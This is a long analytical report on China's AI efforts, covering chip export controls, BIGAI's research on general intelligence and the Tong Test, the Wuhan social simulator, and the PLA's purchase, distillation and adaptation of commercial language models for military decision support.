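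The rule also covers centres that train models for Chinese companies, and centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The full effect won't be visible before mid-February 2027. Direct supply has also shrunk. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping its H200 chip to China, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*.

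### The gap in chips and supply

Huawei's chips remain far behind Nvidia's in arithmetic, though less so in memory. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

| Chip | Planned or actual release | Trillion 4-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B300 | late 2025 | 15,000 | 8.0 |
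| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia R200 | late 2026 | 35,000 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 4,000 | 9.6 |

Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more chips, though this uses more electricity, but its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said it can't make enough chips to meet demand even within China. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is another bottleneck. China's memory makers are growing fast but haven't caught up in this type, according to Playtech's *China își dezvoltă rapid industria semiconductorilor* (2026).

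Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, according to research firm IDC's figures in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). China Telecom's cluster uses about 1.4 percent as many chips as Huawei shipped in those six months. Chip supply is therefore unlikely to prevent a single training run of this size, but it limits how many developers can do such runs at once, how often they can repeat them and how much capacity remains for users.

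The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion in its 2026 annual report. It found that China had made progress but still faced critical limits in processors, memory, chipmaking equipment and alternatives to Nvidia's software, according to UA.News' *US Commission* (2026). It also judged that the gap in computing power remained significant, mainly because of export restrictions, and that the PLA still wanted Nvidia's chips.

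However, AGI's *Chip Nvidia, l'esercito cinese li cerca per le armi IA* (2026) reports that Reuters identified Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips. The restrictions also have a narrower reach than the commission's finding might suggest. Luong argues that they limit the training of frontier models but do little to stop Chinese factories from using open models and collecting industrial data.

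In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba's yearly average is less than 3 percent of that total, and the gap would remain even if the United States lifted all its restrictions on chips.

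## State projects for general intelligence beyond language models

Chinese developers can't match American spending on chips, but some state-funded researchers think more chips would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) anyway. The best known is Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Zhu has argued since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 that language models alone will not reach AGI. BIGAI is instead trying to build an agent that has values, chooses its own tasks and learns by acting in a simulated home, somewhat as a child does.

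### The case against relying on language models

In a speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Zhu called language models statistical pattern matchers with no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes. Zhu told Tencent Technology the same month that building ever larger models is like giving someone a huge pile of exam papers in advance, and that this does not by itself produce general ability.

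The comparison fits some results well, such as Intern-S1-Pro's biology scores. But the claim that language models cannot reason is hard to defend given their results in mathematics and programming. Zhu's claim that these models mostly wait for instructions and have little direct experience of the physical world is easier to defend.

Zhu still sees a role for language models. In March 2025 he likened them to the human subconscious, a base of perception and memory on which researchers should build a system for thinking and deciding. The disagreement is therefore about how much must be added to a language model. According to the Tencent article, most leading Chinese companies accept that language models are not the end point, but see them as the most efficient technology available now.

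The same article suggests that the fall in technology shares in 2026 partly confirms Zhu's warnings. The fall may show that investors paid too much, but share prices are weak evidence of what a language model can learn.

### BIGAI and its backers

BIGAI opened in 2020 with backing from Beijing's city government and the science and education ministries, and with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). Zhu, a computer vision specialist, had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. CSET reports that the institute recruited about 30 scientists trained at leading American and British universities. It hosts a State Key Laboratory, and a science ministry programme has helped fund its research.

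According to CSET, Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. CSET's account does not show that the government agreed.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) identifies the other large state-funded group working on AGI as one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy's Institute of Automation builds the Zidong Taichu models, so the group still works on large models. Some officials also favour copying the brain more closely. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-president of the academy, has proposed building a "virtual brain" based on how people process information, and the national science foundation's 2025 funding guide has a section on brain-inspired AI. These are research aims, and *Wuhan's AI Development* reports no results from them comparable to what language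 models can do.

### How a value function picks a task

BIGAI's slogan is "small data, big tasks". Its researchers want an agent to learn many activities from few examples, by exploring and getting feedback from people. Zhu divides such an agent into three parts. C is the cognitive architecture, which organizes information and decisions. U covers abilities such as seeing, speaking and moving. V is a set of values, which determine the agent's goals.

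Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, a paper that Zhu co-wrote, make the idea of a task more exact. ("Tong" is the Chinese word for "general".) They define a task as a pair:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where each φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a complete state of the world, including where objects are and what people believe. Each fᵢ measures one feature of that state, such as the distance between a cup and the edge of a table, and tᵢ is the required value. φ is the set of states that meet the requirements. A task means getting from any state in the first set to any state in the second. Peng and colleagues use sets because a real room is never in exactly the same state twice.

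A computer can generate any number of such tasks, so the agent needs a way to choose. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there while pursuing a given goal. Peng and colleagues want values that do not depend on a goal, such as a preference for tidiness over mess. The agent combines these values with knowledge of cause and effect to work out which actions would improve things.

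One of their examples is a room where a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. Nobody has told the agent to do anything. *The Tong Test* gives no formula for what happens next, but a simple invented one shows the idea. Suppose the agent rates each state from 0 to 10 for safety and tidiness, and cares three times as much about safety:

V = 3 × safety + tidiness

The room now scores 4 for safety and 6 for tidiness, so V = 18. The agent predicts the result of each possible task and subtracts the effort.

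| Possible task | Safety | Tidiness | V | Gain in V | Effort | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 4 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the cup to the middle | 9 | 6 | 33 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Stack the magazines | 4 | 9 | 21 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agent moves the cup. If it cared only about tidiness, moving the cup would have a net gain of −1 and stacking the magazines would still have a gain of 1, so it would stack the magazines and leave the cup. An observer can therefore learn something about an agent's values by watching what it does without instructions.

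Choosing the features and their weights, or having the agent learn them, is harder than the arithmetic, and so is getting the agent's predictions right. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with values that people define, such as a high value on human safety, and adjusting them through feedback.

It is also unclear how much this differs from a language model with a very general instruction. A model told to keep a home safe might move the cup too. To tell the two apart, testers would need many situations that the designers had not prepared for. *The Tong Test* mentions a crying baby, a banknote beside spilled coffee and a small child who asks for sharp scissors.

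### What the Tong Test measures

The test gives an agent six scores, one for each of five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and one for its values. Each of the six has five levels, which for values run from survival needs up to the good of the group.

The test platform generates many tasks to score an agent's abilities. To score its values, the platform puts the agent in a scene without a stated goal and checks whether it finds something worth doing. Scenes must change each time, or an agent could memorize the answers.

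No one can run infinitely many tests, so Peng and colleagues propose a limited sample that combines different abilities and values, which makes the choice of sample very important. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher quoted in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, considers standard tests of this kind useful tools but not definitive measurements, since general intelligence, unlike temperature, has no precise definition.

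BIGAI has built much of the necessary simulated world. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform with 115 indoor scenes, a connected outdoor city and thousands of objects. The code is public. Software makes new homes by cutting existing ones into rooms, joining the rooms at the door frames, and then moving or replacing some of the furniture. Human designers remove results that make no sense.

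The platform offers 28 kinds of interaction with objects. These allow a vast number of combinations, but the range is still much narrower than the "infinite tasks" that BIGAI requires of an AGI. Some background characters in these scenes run partly on language models, which fits Zhu's view of such models as components.

### TongTong and the child comparison

BIGAI's own agent is TongTong, a virtual girl. The institute presented her in January 2024 and compared her abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. Version 2.0 followed that April, and the institute said it was comparable to a five- or six-year-old. Version 3.0, released in March 2026, upgraded her spatial, cognitive and social skills. It came out alongside TongBrain, software that connects such agents to robots.

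According to the Tencent article, some of TongTong's abilities had reached the level of a five- or six-year-old by the team's own measure, the same age BIGAI claimed more than two years earlier. The reported age therefore shows no progress, though the agent may have improved in ways that a single age doesn't capture. The article also notes that TongTong does not yet have a working business model.

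The institute has published much more detail about its tests of other developers' models. In *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) first asked parents about 124 behaviours of children aged three to six. One question was whether a child would warn a parent who was carrying a pile of books towards a puddle. The team used 333 of the responses to match tasks to ages.

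The researchers then connected GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one model each from Alibaba and ByteDance to a virtual child in a simulated home. They gave each of them pictures, a text description of the objects and a list of possible actions. Each model tried eight tasks ten times each, for a maximum of 100 points per task.

| Tasks | Models' scores |
| --- | --- |
| Packing a suitcase | Above 50 for some models |
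| Understanding buttons, tidying a desk, choosing a gift, sorting and counting objects | Around 30 |
| Building with blocks, doing a jigsaw, cleaning a room | Lower still |

Six-year-olds averaged more than 50 on every task. The models did better at tasks that mainly required thinking than at those that required long series of movements.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The children's scores came mostly from their parents' opinions, while researchers graded the models by hand. The team also dropped tasks such as counting to ten because they are too easy for machines, which is reasonable for finding weaknesses but lowers the "age" a model can reach. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody had trained them for these tasks.

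TongTong did not take part, so the study can't show that BIGAI's approach works better. Peng, He and colleagues also write that no agent yet has all the abilities of the first stage, which corresponds to ages up to six. The claim about TongTong covers only some abilities, so this doesn't contradict it, but it does make "five- or six-year-old" a misleading summary. Neither this study nor *The Tong Test* measures how much data an agent needs, so they don't test the "small data" half of the slogan.

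BIGAI has shown that it can build a rich simulated world and an agent, TongTong, that acts in it. Its case for its approach would be much stronger if it tested TongTong and a current language-model agent in the same unfamiliar homes, with outside researchers choosing the tasks.

### The Wuhan social simulator

Zhu is also chief scientist of the Peking University-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which opened in November 2022. Its main project is a "large-scale social simulator", which extends the idea from a home to a city.

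The simulator fills a three-dimensional model of a city with agents that represent people. Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent systems laboratory, said in March 2025 that it builds a virtual society of millions. To test a policy, officials could run the simulation with and without a new rule and compare the results. Zhu presents this as a way around a basic problem in social science: researchers can't rerun a city's history with one thing changed.

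The simulator's developers say it advises officials and doesn't make decisions itself. Its proposed uses are monitoring how people move around a city, warning of threats to public safety, preventing school bullying and predicting the long-term effects of policies. Officials could test a transport policy on invented people with realistic habits, but a warning about a particular school requires data about real pupils. Zhu has said that the platform combines data on individuals, groups and public services.

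The institute's executive director, Wu Zhiqiang, said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete, and the institute released version 1.0 that October. Hannas and colleagues do not report that anyone has tested the platform's forecasts against later events, or that Wuhan's government has based any decision on it. A simulation with millions of agents can still be badly wrong if the agents don't react as people do.

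Hannas and colleagues nevertheless describe the project as "a design for total management" of society and expect Beijing to extend it nationwide if it succeeds. They also think the project is meant to make the AI more general by exposing it to real human activity. The concern is understandable given the developers' large stated ambitions. Zhu denies that the simulator is a "city brain", the usual Chinese name for software that monitors and manages a city.

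Some of the evidence for a national effort is weak. Hannas and colleagues treat a passage in the national science foundation's 2025 guide as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. The passage they quote calls for realistic simulations with many agents but does not name the Wuhan project. They also cite AgentSociety, a simulator that 16 Tsinghua researchers presented in February 2025, as continued work on the same idea. But language models drive AgentSociety's agents, so it is poor evidence that China is turning to a different kind of AI.

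Another AGI programme, in Wuhan, is easier to observe. In 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" for the city's industry. By September 2024, Wuhan's AI computing centre was reportedly serving 300 companies. That is substantial use of AI, but renting out computing power and adapting models for factories would be worthwhile even if AGI were never achieved.

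### Whether general intelligence is state policy

Hannas and colleagues call AGI a "national goal". Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, calls it a top-priority project of the Communist Party. But the consultancy Sinolytics finds in *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) that China had not officially made AGI a national goal, although the idea was appearing more often in policy and had reached the Politburo, the party's top leadership, in April 2023.

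Johnson's best evidence comes from local governments, which have named AGI in their documents and committed public bodies to support it. Beijing helped found BIGAI and in 2023 adopted measures that called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including through robots and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai launched an AGI research programme in April 2025.

The evidence that AGI is a top national priority is weaker. Johnson cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but the passage Johnson quotes is about "general large models", meaning general-purpose ones, and models for particular industries. Johnson also argues that the AI Plus policy made AGI a benchmark for modernization. The policy's numerical targets, however, are for how widely people use smart devices and agents. A statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is certain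 to arrive is evidence of the views of a private company's head rather than of state policy.

Both sides wrote before the five-year plan of March 2026, which partly supports each. According to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the plan's brief phrase about general AI is the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document. Sinolytics' description needs updating because the state now names AGI as a subject of research, though the plan sets no date or target for it.

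Trivium China suggests that the cautious wording of the 15th Five-Year Plan may mean Beijing doubts that larger models are the only route to AGI, which would benefit BIGAI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter article, similarly finds that the plan leaves room for several technical approaches but focuses more on near-term uses.

Companies mostly have the same priorities. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and links to physical products, and talk less about AGI than American ones do. The exceptions include the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

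Part of the dispute is over what AGI means. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories define it as "smart enough to do human work". By that definition, a policy that puts capable agents into every industry is also a policy for AGI, which makes Johnson's reading of AI Plus more reasonable. Zhu's much stricter definition requires an agent that chooses its own tasks, acts on its own values and handles an unlimited range of situations. The state funds research towards that kind of AGI, but its main AI policies would change little if the research failed.

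In the Tencent interview, Zhu complained that investors only want projects they can package and sell quickly, and that original research needing five or ten years struggles to find support. These complaints also suggest that Zhu does not lead a favoured national project.

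## How the army buys and adapts AI models

In the purchasing documents that American researchers have described, PLA units that request a specific language model choose one from a company such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu (Z.ai). China's state defence groups have struggled to develop such technology, so under military-civil fusion the armed forces look to commercial suppliers for "intelligentization", the PLA's word for building AI into weapons, command and operations. Open-weight models make this unusually easy, because a unit can obtain one without the developer's help or knowledge.

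### From a public notice to an isolated network

The documents suggest a five-step route, but researchers have pieced it together from many projects and have not traced any single model through all five steps.

1. A PLA unit publishes a request for proposal (RFP), a notice that describes what it wants and invites bids.
2. Companies bid. The winner need not be the model's developer. It can be a contractor that supplies servers, installs someone else's model and writes software around it.
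3. The contractor downloads the model's weights on a computer with internet access.
4. It copies them to servers on a military network that has no connection to the internet.
5. The contractor or the unit adapts the model to military work.

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to leave its parameters unchanged and use software that searches the unit's own files for passages relevant to a question, then gives them to the model with the question. Fine-tuning takes more computing power but can teach the model a unit's vocabulary and document formats. It also creates a security risk, because a model trained on secret reports may reproduce them for someone who isn't cleared to read them. NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*, an article on a 2025 study by the security company Recorded Future, mentions this risk. Zoe Haver, who wrote the study, also pointed out that Chinese intelligence reports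 often contain party ideology, so a model trained on them would have the same bias.

Once the model is on an isolated network, its developer can't see what the unit asks it or switch it off. The model registry doesn't apply to such internal uses either. But the unit has to keep using the same version until someone brings in new weights.

### CSET's study of 9,000 notices

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (RFPs) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, or about 12 a day. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find these RFPs in a larger set of purchasing documents. A language model also translated each RFP into English and extracted the main facts about the project. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text.

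The "AI-related" category includes data storage, virtual reality and smart manufacturing if they support AI or autonomous technology. For cyber defence and satellite tracking, the researchers also included some notices that may not involve AI. The total is therefore a better guide to the range of technology the PLA is seeking than to the number of AI systems it wants.

The study focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later work. Besides software that advises commanders, PLA units asked for tools to translate Ukrainian documents, predict tides and fog, and recognize submarines in sonar recordings. One base-security order listed more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another unit wanted to screen the online activity of thousands of people, possibly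 its own personnel, for gambling and the use of software that gets around China's internet controls. A third unit wanted a "fake sample library" of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, and the PLA also asked for software to detect them.

Most of the RFPs have relatively small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none is for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is trying out many prototypes and doesn't expect each one to succeed. That is plausible, but the small budgets may also reflect which documents they studied. The dataset contains no classified documents, and the PLA aims these notices especially at companies that have not worked with it before. A large or secret project would more likely go to an established supplier without a public notice.

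Outsiders can't easily repeat the study because the RFPs are no longer online and the researchers quote from them without identifying individual documents, though they invite questions about their sources. The researchers also don't count requests by task or technique, because many notices are too vague or cover several. Readers therefore have to rely on the researchers' impression of where the requests cluster, such as in finding ships and submarines.

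### Notices that name a model

CSET's dataset ends a few days after DeepSeek released the model that made it famous, so the evidence on DeepSeek comes from later documents. Before that release, Chinese military researchers had worked with foreign open-weight models. A 2024 paper described ChatBIT, a military assistant built on Llama, an American model from Meta. *Moolenaar* (2024), from the House Select Committee on China, called ChatBIT a platform that supports the PLA with real-time intelligence, which is a stronger claim than a research paper can support.

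The military then switched quickly to DeepSeek. The company's technology appeared in military procurement records by the end of February 2025, about two months after the release, NZ Herald reports. In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Several of the procurement documents named DeepSeek and only one named Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's account of the review.

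More names appear in a joint investigative report that the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China released on 20 November. It mainly covers American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, with less on the PLA's purchases. Over seven months the committees collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and received classified briefings. The report is also advocacy. The two Republican chairmen want Chinese models out of federal systems, and the Select Committee titled its press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). But the notices the report cites are quite specific.

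The table combines the committees' examples, as reported in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), with some from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, two of the CSET researchers.

| Date | Models named | What the buyer wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model on an office network, open to local adaptation |
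| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training facility in Anhui province |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths and images |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and agent development on a network without internet |
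| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and support for clinical decisions |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training facility |

The March 2025 and July 2026 cyber notices may concern the same project, because the units behind them used the same phrases, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", to describe what the model should support. A cyber training facility lets people practise on computer systems set aside for that purpose. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

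The May 2026 document was a request for comments, which comes before a request for bids, but it shows that the buyer wants four model families on one network. This suggests that the buyer doesn't plan to depend on any one developer. Much of the rest is ordinary office and hospital work that civilian organizations also give to language models.

### What a notice proves

A purchasing notice is good evidence of what a particular unit wanted at a particular time, but it does not show that anyone delivered a working system or that soldiers used it. Probasco and colleagues say they did not measure adoption. HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială* reports that Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its 2025 review existed. A contract award would be stronger evidence, and a record that the unit had tested and accepted the system would be stronger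 still.

A procurement notice also doesn't show that the model's developer agreed to the army's use of it. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customized Qwen models for customer support on servers in the United States, and that it has never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. DoorDash, which also uses Chinese models, said the same about payments and agreements. A PLA contractor can use Qwen on the same terms without Alibaba knowing. ChatBIT is an even clearer example, because it was built on Meta's Llama and Meta almost certainly did not intend to supply the Chinese army.

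CSET, Reuters, the Jamestown Foundation and the House committees have reported similar findings, but their reports are not fully independent. They all draw on the PLA's public notices, and some of them have probably read the same ones. The NZ Herald reports that China has tightened its control over information about military purchases since about 2023, so a future drop in notices would not necessarily mean that the PLA is buying less.

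### The visits to Zhipu

The House committees also report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is understood to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means the information is credible but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement.

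If the finding is right, it is more informative than any of the notices. Anyone can download GLM, so the visitors presumably went to Zhipu for something else. They may have wanted technical help or early access to a model, but the visit could also have been a security inspection or a sales meeting that came to nothing. The committees don't say what the visitors discussed, though their report has a classified annex, so they may have evidence that the public can't judge.

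The bureau would have had reason to be interested. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. Zhipu has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 2025, which bars it from buying advanced American chips without a licence. The company says the listing has no factual basis, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*.

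### Training on the output of American models

Some military researchers have trained AI models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases.

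Researchers at PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted a model that could work with military source code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The finished model could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes the code that GPT-3.5 processed as sensitive, which would mean the researchers sent an American company the kind of material they were trying to protect.

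Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training examples for a program that sorts social media posts. Two other cases, from the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences, involved shrinking image-recognition models to fit on drones and other field equipment. Reuters doesn't say that the larger models were American. Shrinking one's own model is ordinary engineering, so the 80 documents should not all count as uses of American AI.

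Cheung argues that military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models, which are harder to reproduce than correct answers. The two named examples are more modest than that claim suggests, since GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation. By the time Unit 96941 published its paper in 2025, researchers could have downloaded stronger Chinese models to summarize code instead of using OpenAI's. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation does not make anyone independent of the leading models.

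Military researchers also worry about others copying their models. In January 2026 a team at the PLA's Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's abilities from its public answers.

Anthropic responded that it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to firms under Beijing's control, and warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI, the PLA and China's foreign ministry did not respond to Reuters. China's commerce ministry has called the broader American accusations against Chinese companies groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to design changes, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on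 overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Neither statement addresses what military researchers do.

### Demand for Nvidia chips

PLA units ask for American chips as well as Chinese models. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for proposals for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024 one unit sought a supplier that could provide 10 million core hours on a supercomputer (equal to 1,000 processor cores running for nearly 14 months) and also Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. In July 2025 another asked for a server with Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market.

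The May 2025 request in the table was for sixteen Nvidia H100s, to be used with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That is far fewer than the 8,192 chips China Telecom used for Xing4.1. At two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Retraining all its parameters, at the usual 16 bytes each, takes about 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s hold 1,280. The laboratory may have had other plans for the chips, but the order is about the right size for adapting the model and much larger than it needed to run one copy.

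Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA doesn't need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them because of security concerns, but the RFPs show that some units want them. A company spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters in 2025 that recycling small quantities of old chips enables nothing new, and that military use of restricted products would be impossible without Nvidia's support, software and maintenance. His second claim seems too strong for a laboratory that has sixteen chips and has already downloaded a model.

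Reuters could not tell whether the chips in its documents entered China before the US restrictions of September 2022. Stockpiling could explain many of the A100s, which appear in 35 patent filings according to The Decoder, but is unlikely to explain the H100s, which had barely gone on sale by then.

The PLA also wants Chinese hardware. Many of the requests for proposals that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology. Cheung, who studied several hundred tenders over six months of 2025, found that the PLA was increasingly turning to contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's chips. According to HotNews.ro, Reuters also saw PLA demand for Huawei chips but could not confirm the trend.

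American chips may matter more to the PLA indirectly, through the companies whose models it downloads. Zhipu stated in its listing prospectus that it had bought no export-controlled Nvidia chips since August 2023. In December 2026 CNN reported research by the intelligence firm Tesari suggesting that Zhipu gets much of its computing from Nvidia chips through a Chinese cloud company, according to World Journal. Both could be true, since Zhipu could rent time on chips without buying them. CNN did not establish which chips Zhipu used or whether anyone had broken the law.

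McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA relies on commercial developers for its best models, so restrictions that slow those developers will slow the PLA too. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres will test this argument. According to people familiar with the companies, cited by VOA, the rule could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally due that month, into 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas computing. Such delays would affect a unit that needs the strongest available model for cyber work, but probably not one that translates documents or drafts medical records, because the models it can already download are good enough and export rules cannot revoke access to them.

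## AI that advises commanders

Many of the PLA's requests for AI are for decision-support systems, which gather information, predict events or propose options to a human commander. PLA universities also build such systems and publish some of the results, mostly about how fast the software works. Finding out whether the software leads to better decisions is much harder, partly because China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

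### Speed and inexperience

Intelligentization is the third stage of the PLA's modernization, after mechanization, which gave the army modern machines, and informatization, which connected them through networks. Probasco and colleagues explain how AI fits two of the PLA's ideas about fighting. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an enemy by striking the parts that hold its forces together, such as sensors, command posts and communications. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI helps find and hit those weak points. In both, the advantage goes to the side that gets through the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop) first.

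China's leaders also want AI because they do not trust their own chain of command and fear being overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict, the same CSET researchers wrote in a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Almost no serving Chinese officer has commanded troops in a major war, and the leaders hope AI will make up for that inexperience and anticipate the enemy's moves.

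But the lack of wars also leaves the PLA short of data. According to the essay, the PLA lacks many of the datasets that military AI needs, such as classified images of foreign equipment and recordings of its radar signals. The software therefore has to learn largely from exercises and simulations designed by officers who have never fought a war.

### From sensor data to a ranked list of plans

A full decision-support system fuses data, predicts what will happen, generates options and ranks them. Many real systems do only one or two of these.

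Fusion combines reports from different sources into one picture. Suppose a radar places a ship 100 km from the coast with a typical error of 2 km, and a satellite places it at 104 km with a typical error of 1 km. A standard method weights each measurement by one divided by its squared error, which gives weights of 0.25 and 1:

(0.25 × 100 + 1 × 104) / 1.25 = 103.2 km

The combined estimate has a typical error of about 0.9 km, smaller than either sensor's alone. But this holds only if both sensors saw the same ship. If they saw different ships, the software has merged the two into one and placed it where there may be no ship.

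Language models could help when reports conflict because they can read reports that don't fit a fixed format. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) gives the example of a drone video showing four vehicles, a patrol report of a "small" convoy and an intercepted fuel request that mentions a number of trucks. A model could treat the mismatch as a clue instead of hiding it by averaging the reports, but it could also invent an explanation, which averaging can't do.

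Prediction software estimates what the enemy intends. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), most of them at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, propose using a "temporal knowledge graph", a network of facts in which each link has a time, to infer what an aircraft is about to do. Such methods learn from past behaviour, so an enemy who knows this can fly a misleading pattern.

A language model can draft plans. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model specialized in command and control. When asked how a commander reaches a decision, the model lists steps that include analysing the enemy, judging the situation and drawing up a plan. Several of the researchers also worked on *Aiwu Large Model+*, a system from the armed police's engineering university in Xi'an that handles military vocabulary and can pass instructions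 to unmanned platforms. Qiu and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2024 and it appeared in March 2026, so published designs can be well over a year behind current work.

The software can rank the plans by running each one through a simulated wargame and comparing the scores. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a general design for such software, includes this step but notes that the simulations currently follow fixed rules. A plan that exploits a mistake in the rules can therefore score highest.

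### What the PLA asks companies to build

At the strategic level, PLA units want software that combines news, social media and business data to predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters, according to the requests for proposals that Probasco and colleagues read. One unit wanted several large models to work together on video, images, speech, text and code. Another wanted software to help operational commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events".

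Such forecasts are difficult because the events are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cities will see serious unrest next month, and a system correctly flags nine of them but also flags 5 percent of the quiet cities. It produces about 50 false alarms, so only about 15 percent of its warnings are right, which an officer who sees one warning at a time would not notice.

Opponents can also feed the system false information. The *Foreign Affairs* essay mentions flooding social media with fake signals and disrupting commercial satellite imagery. The effect of honest signals also becomes less predictable. A government that moves an aircraft carrier to show resolve expects foreign officials to interpret the move, but a model may summarize it for them first.

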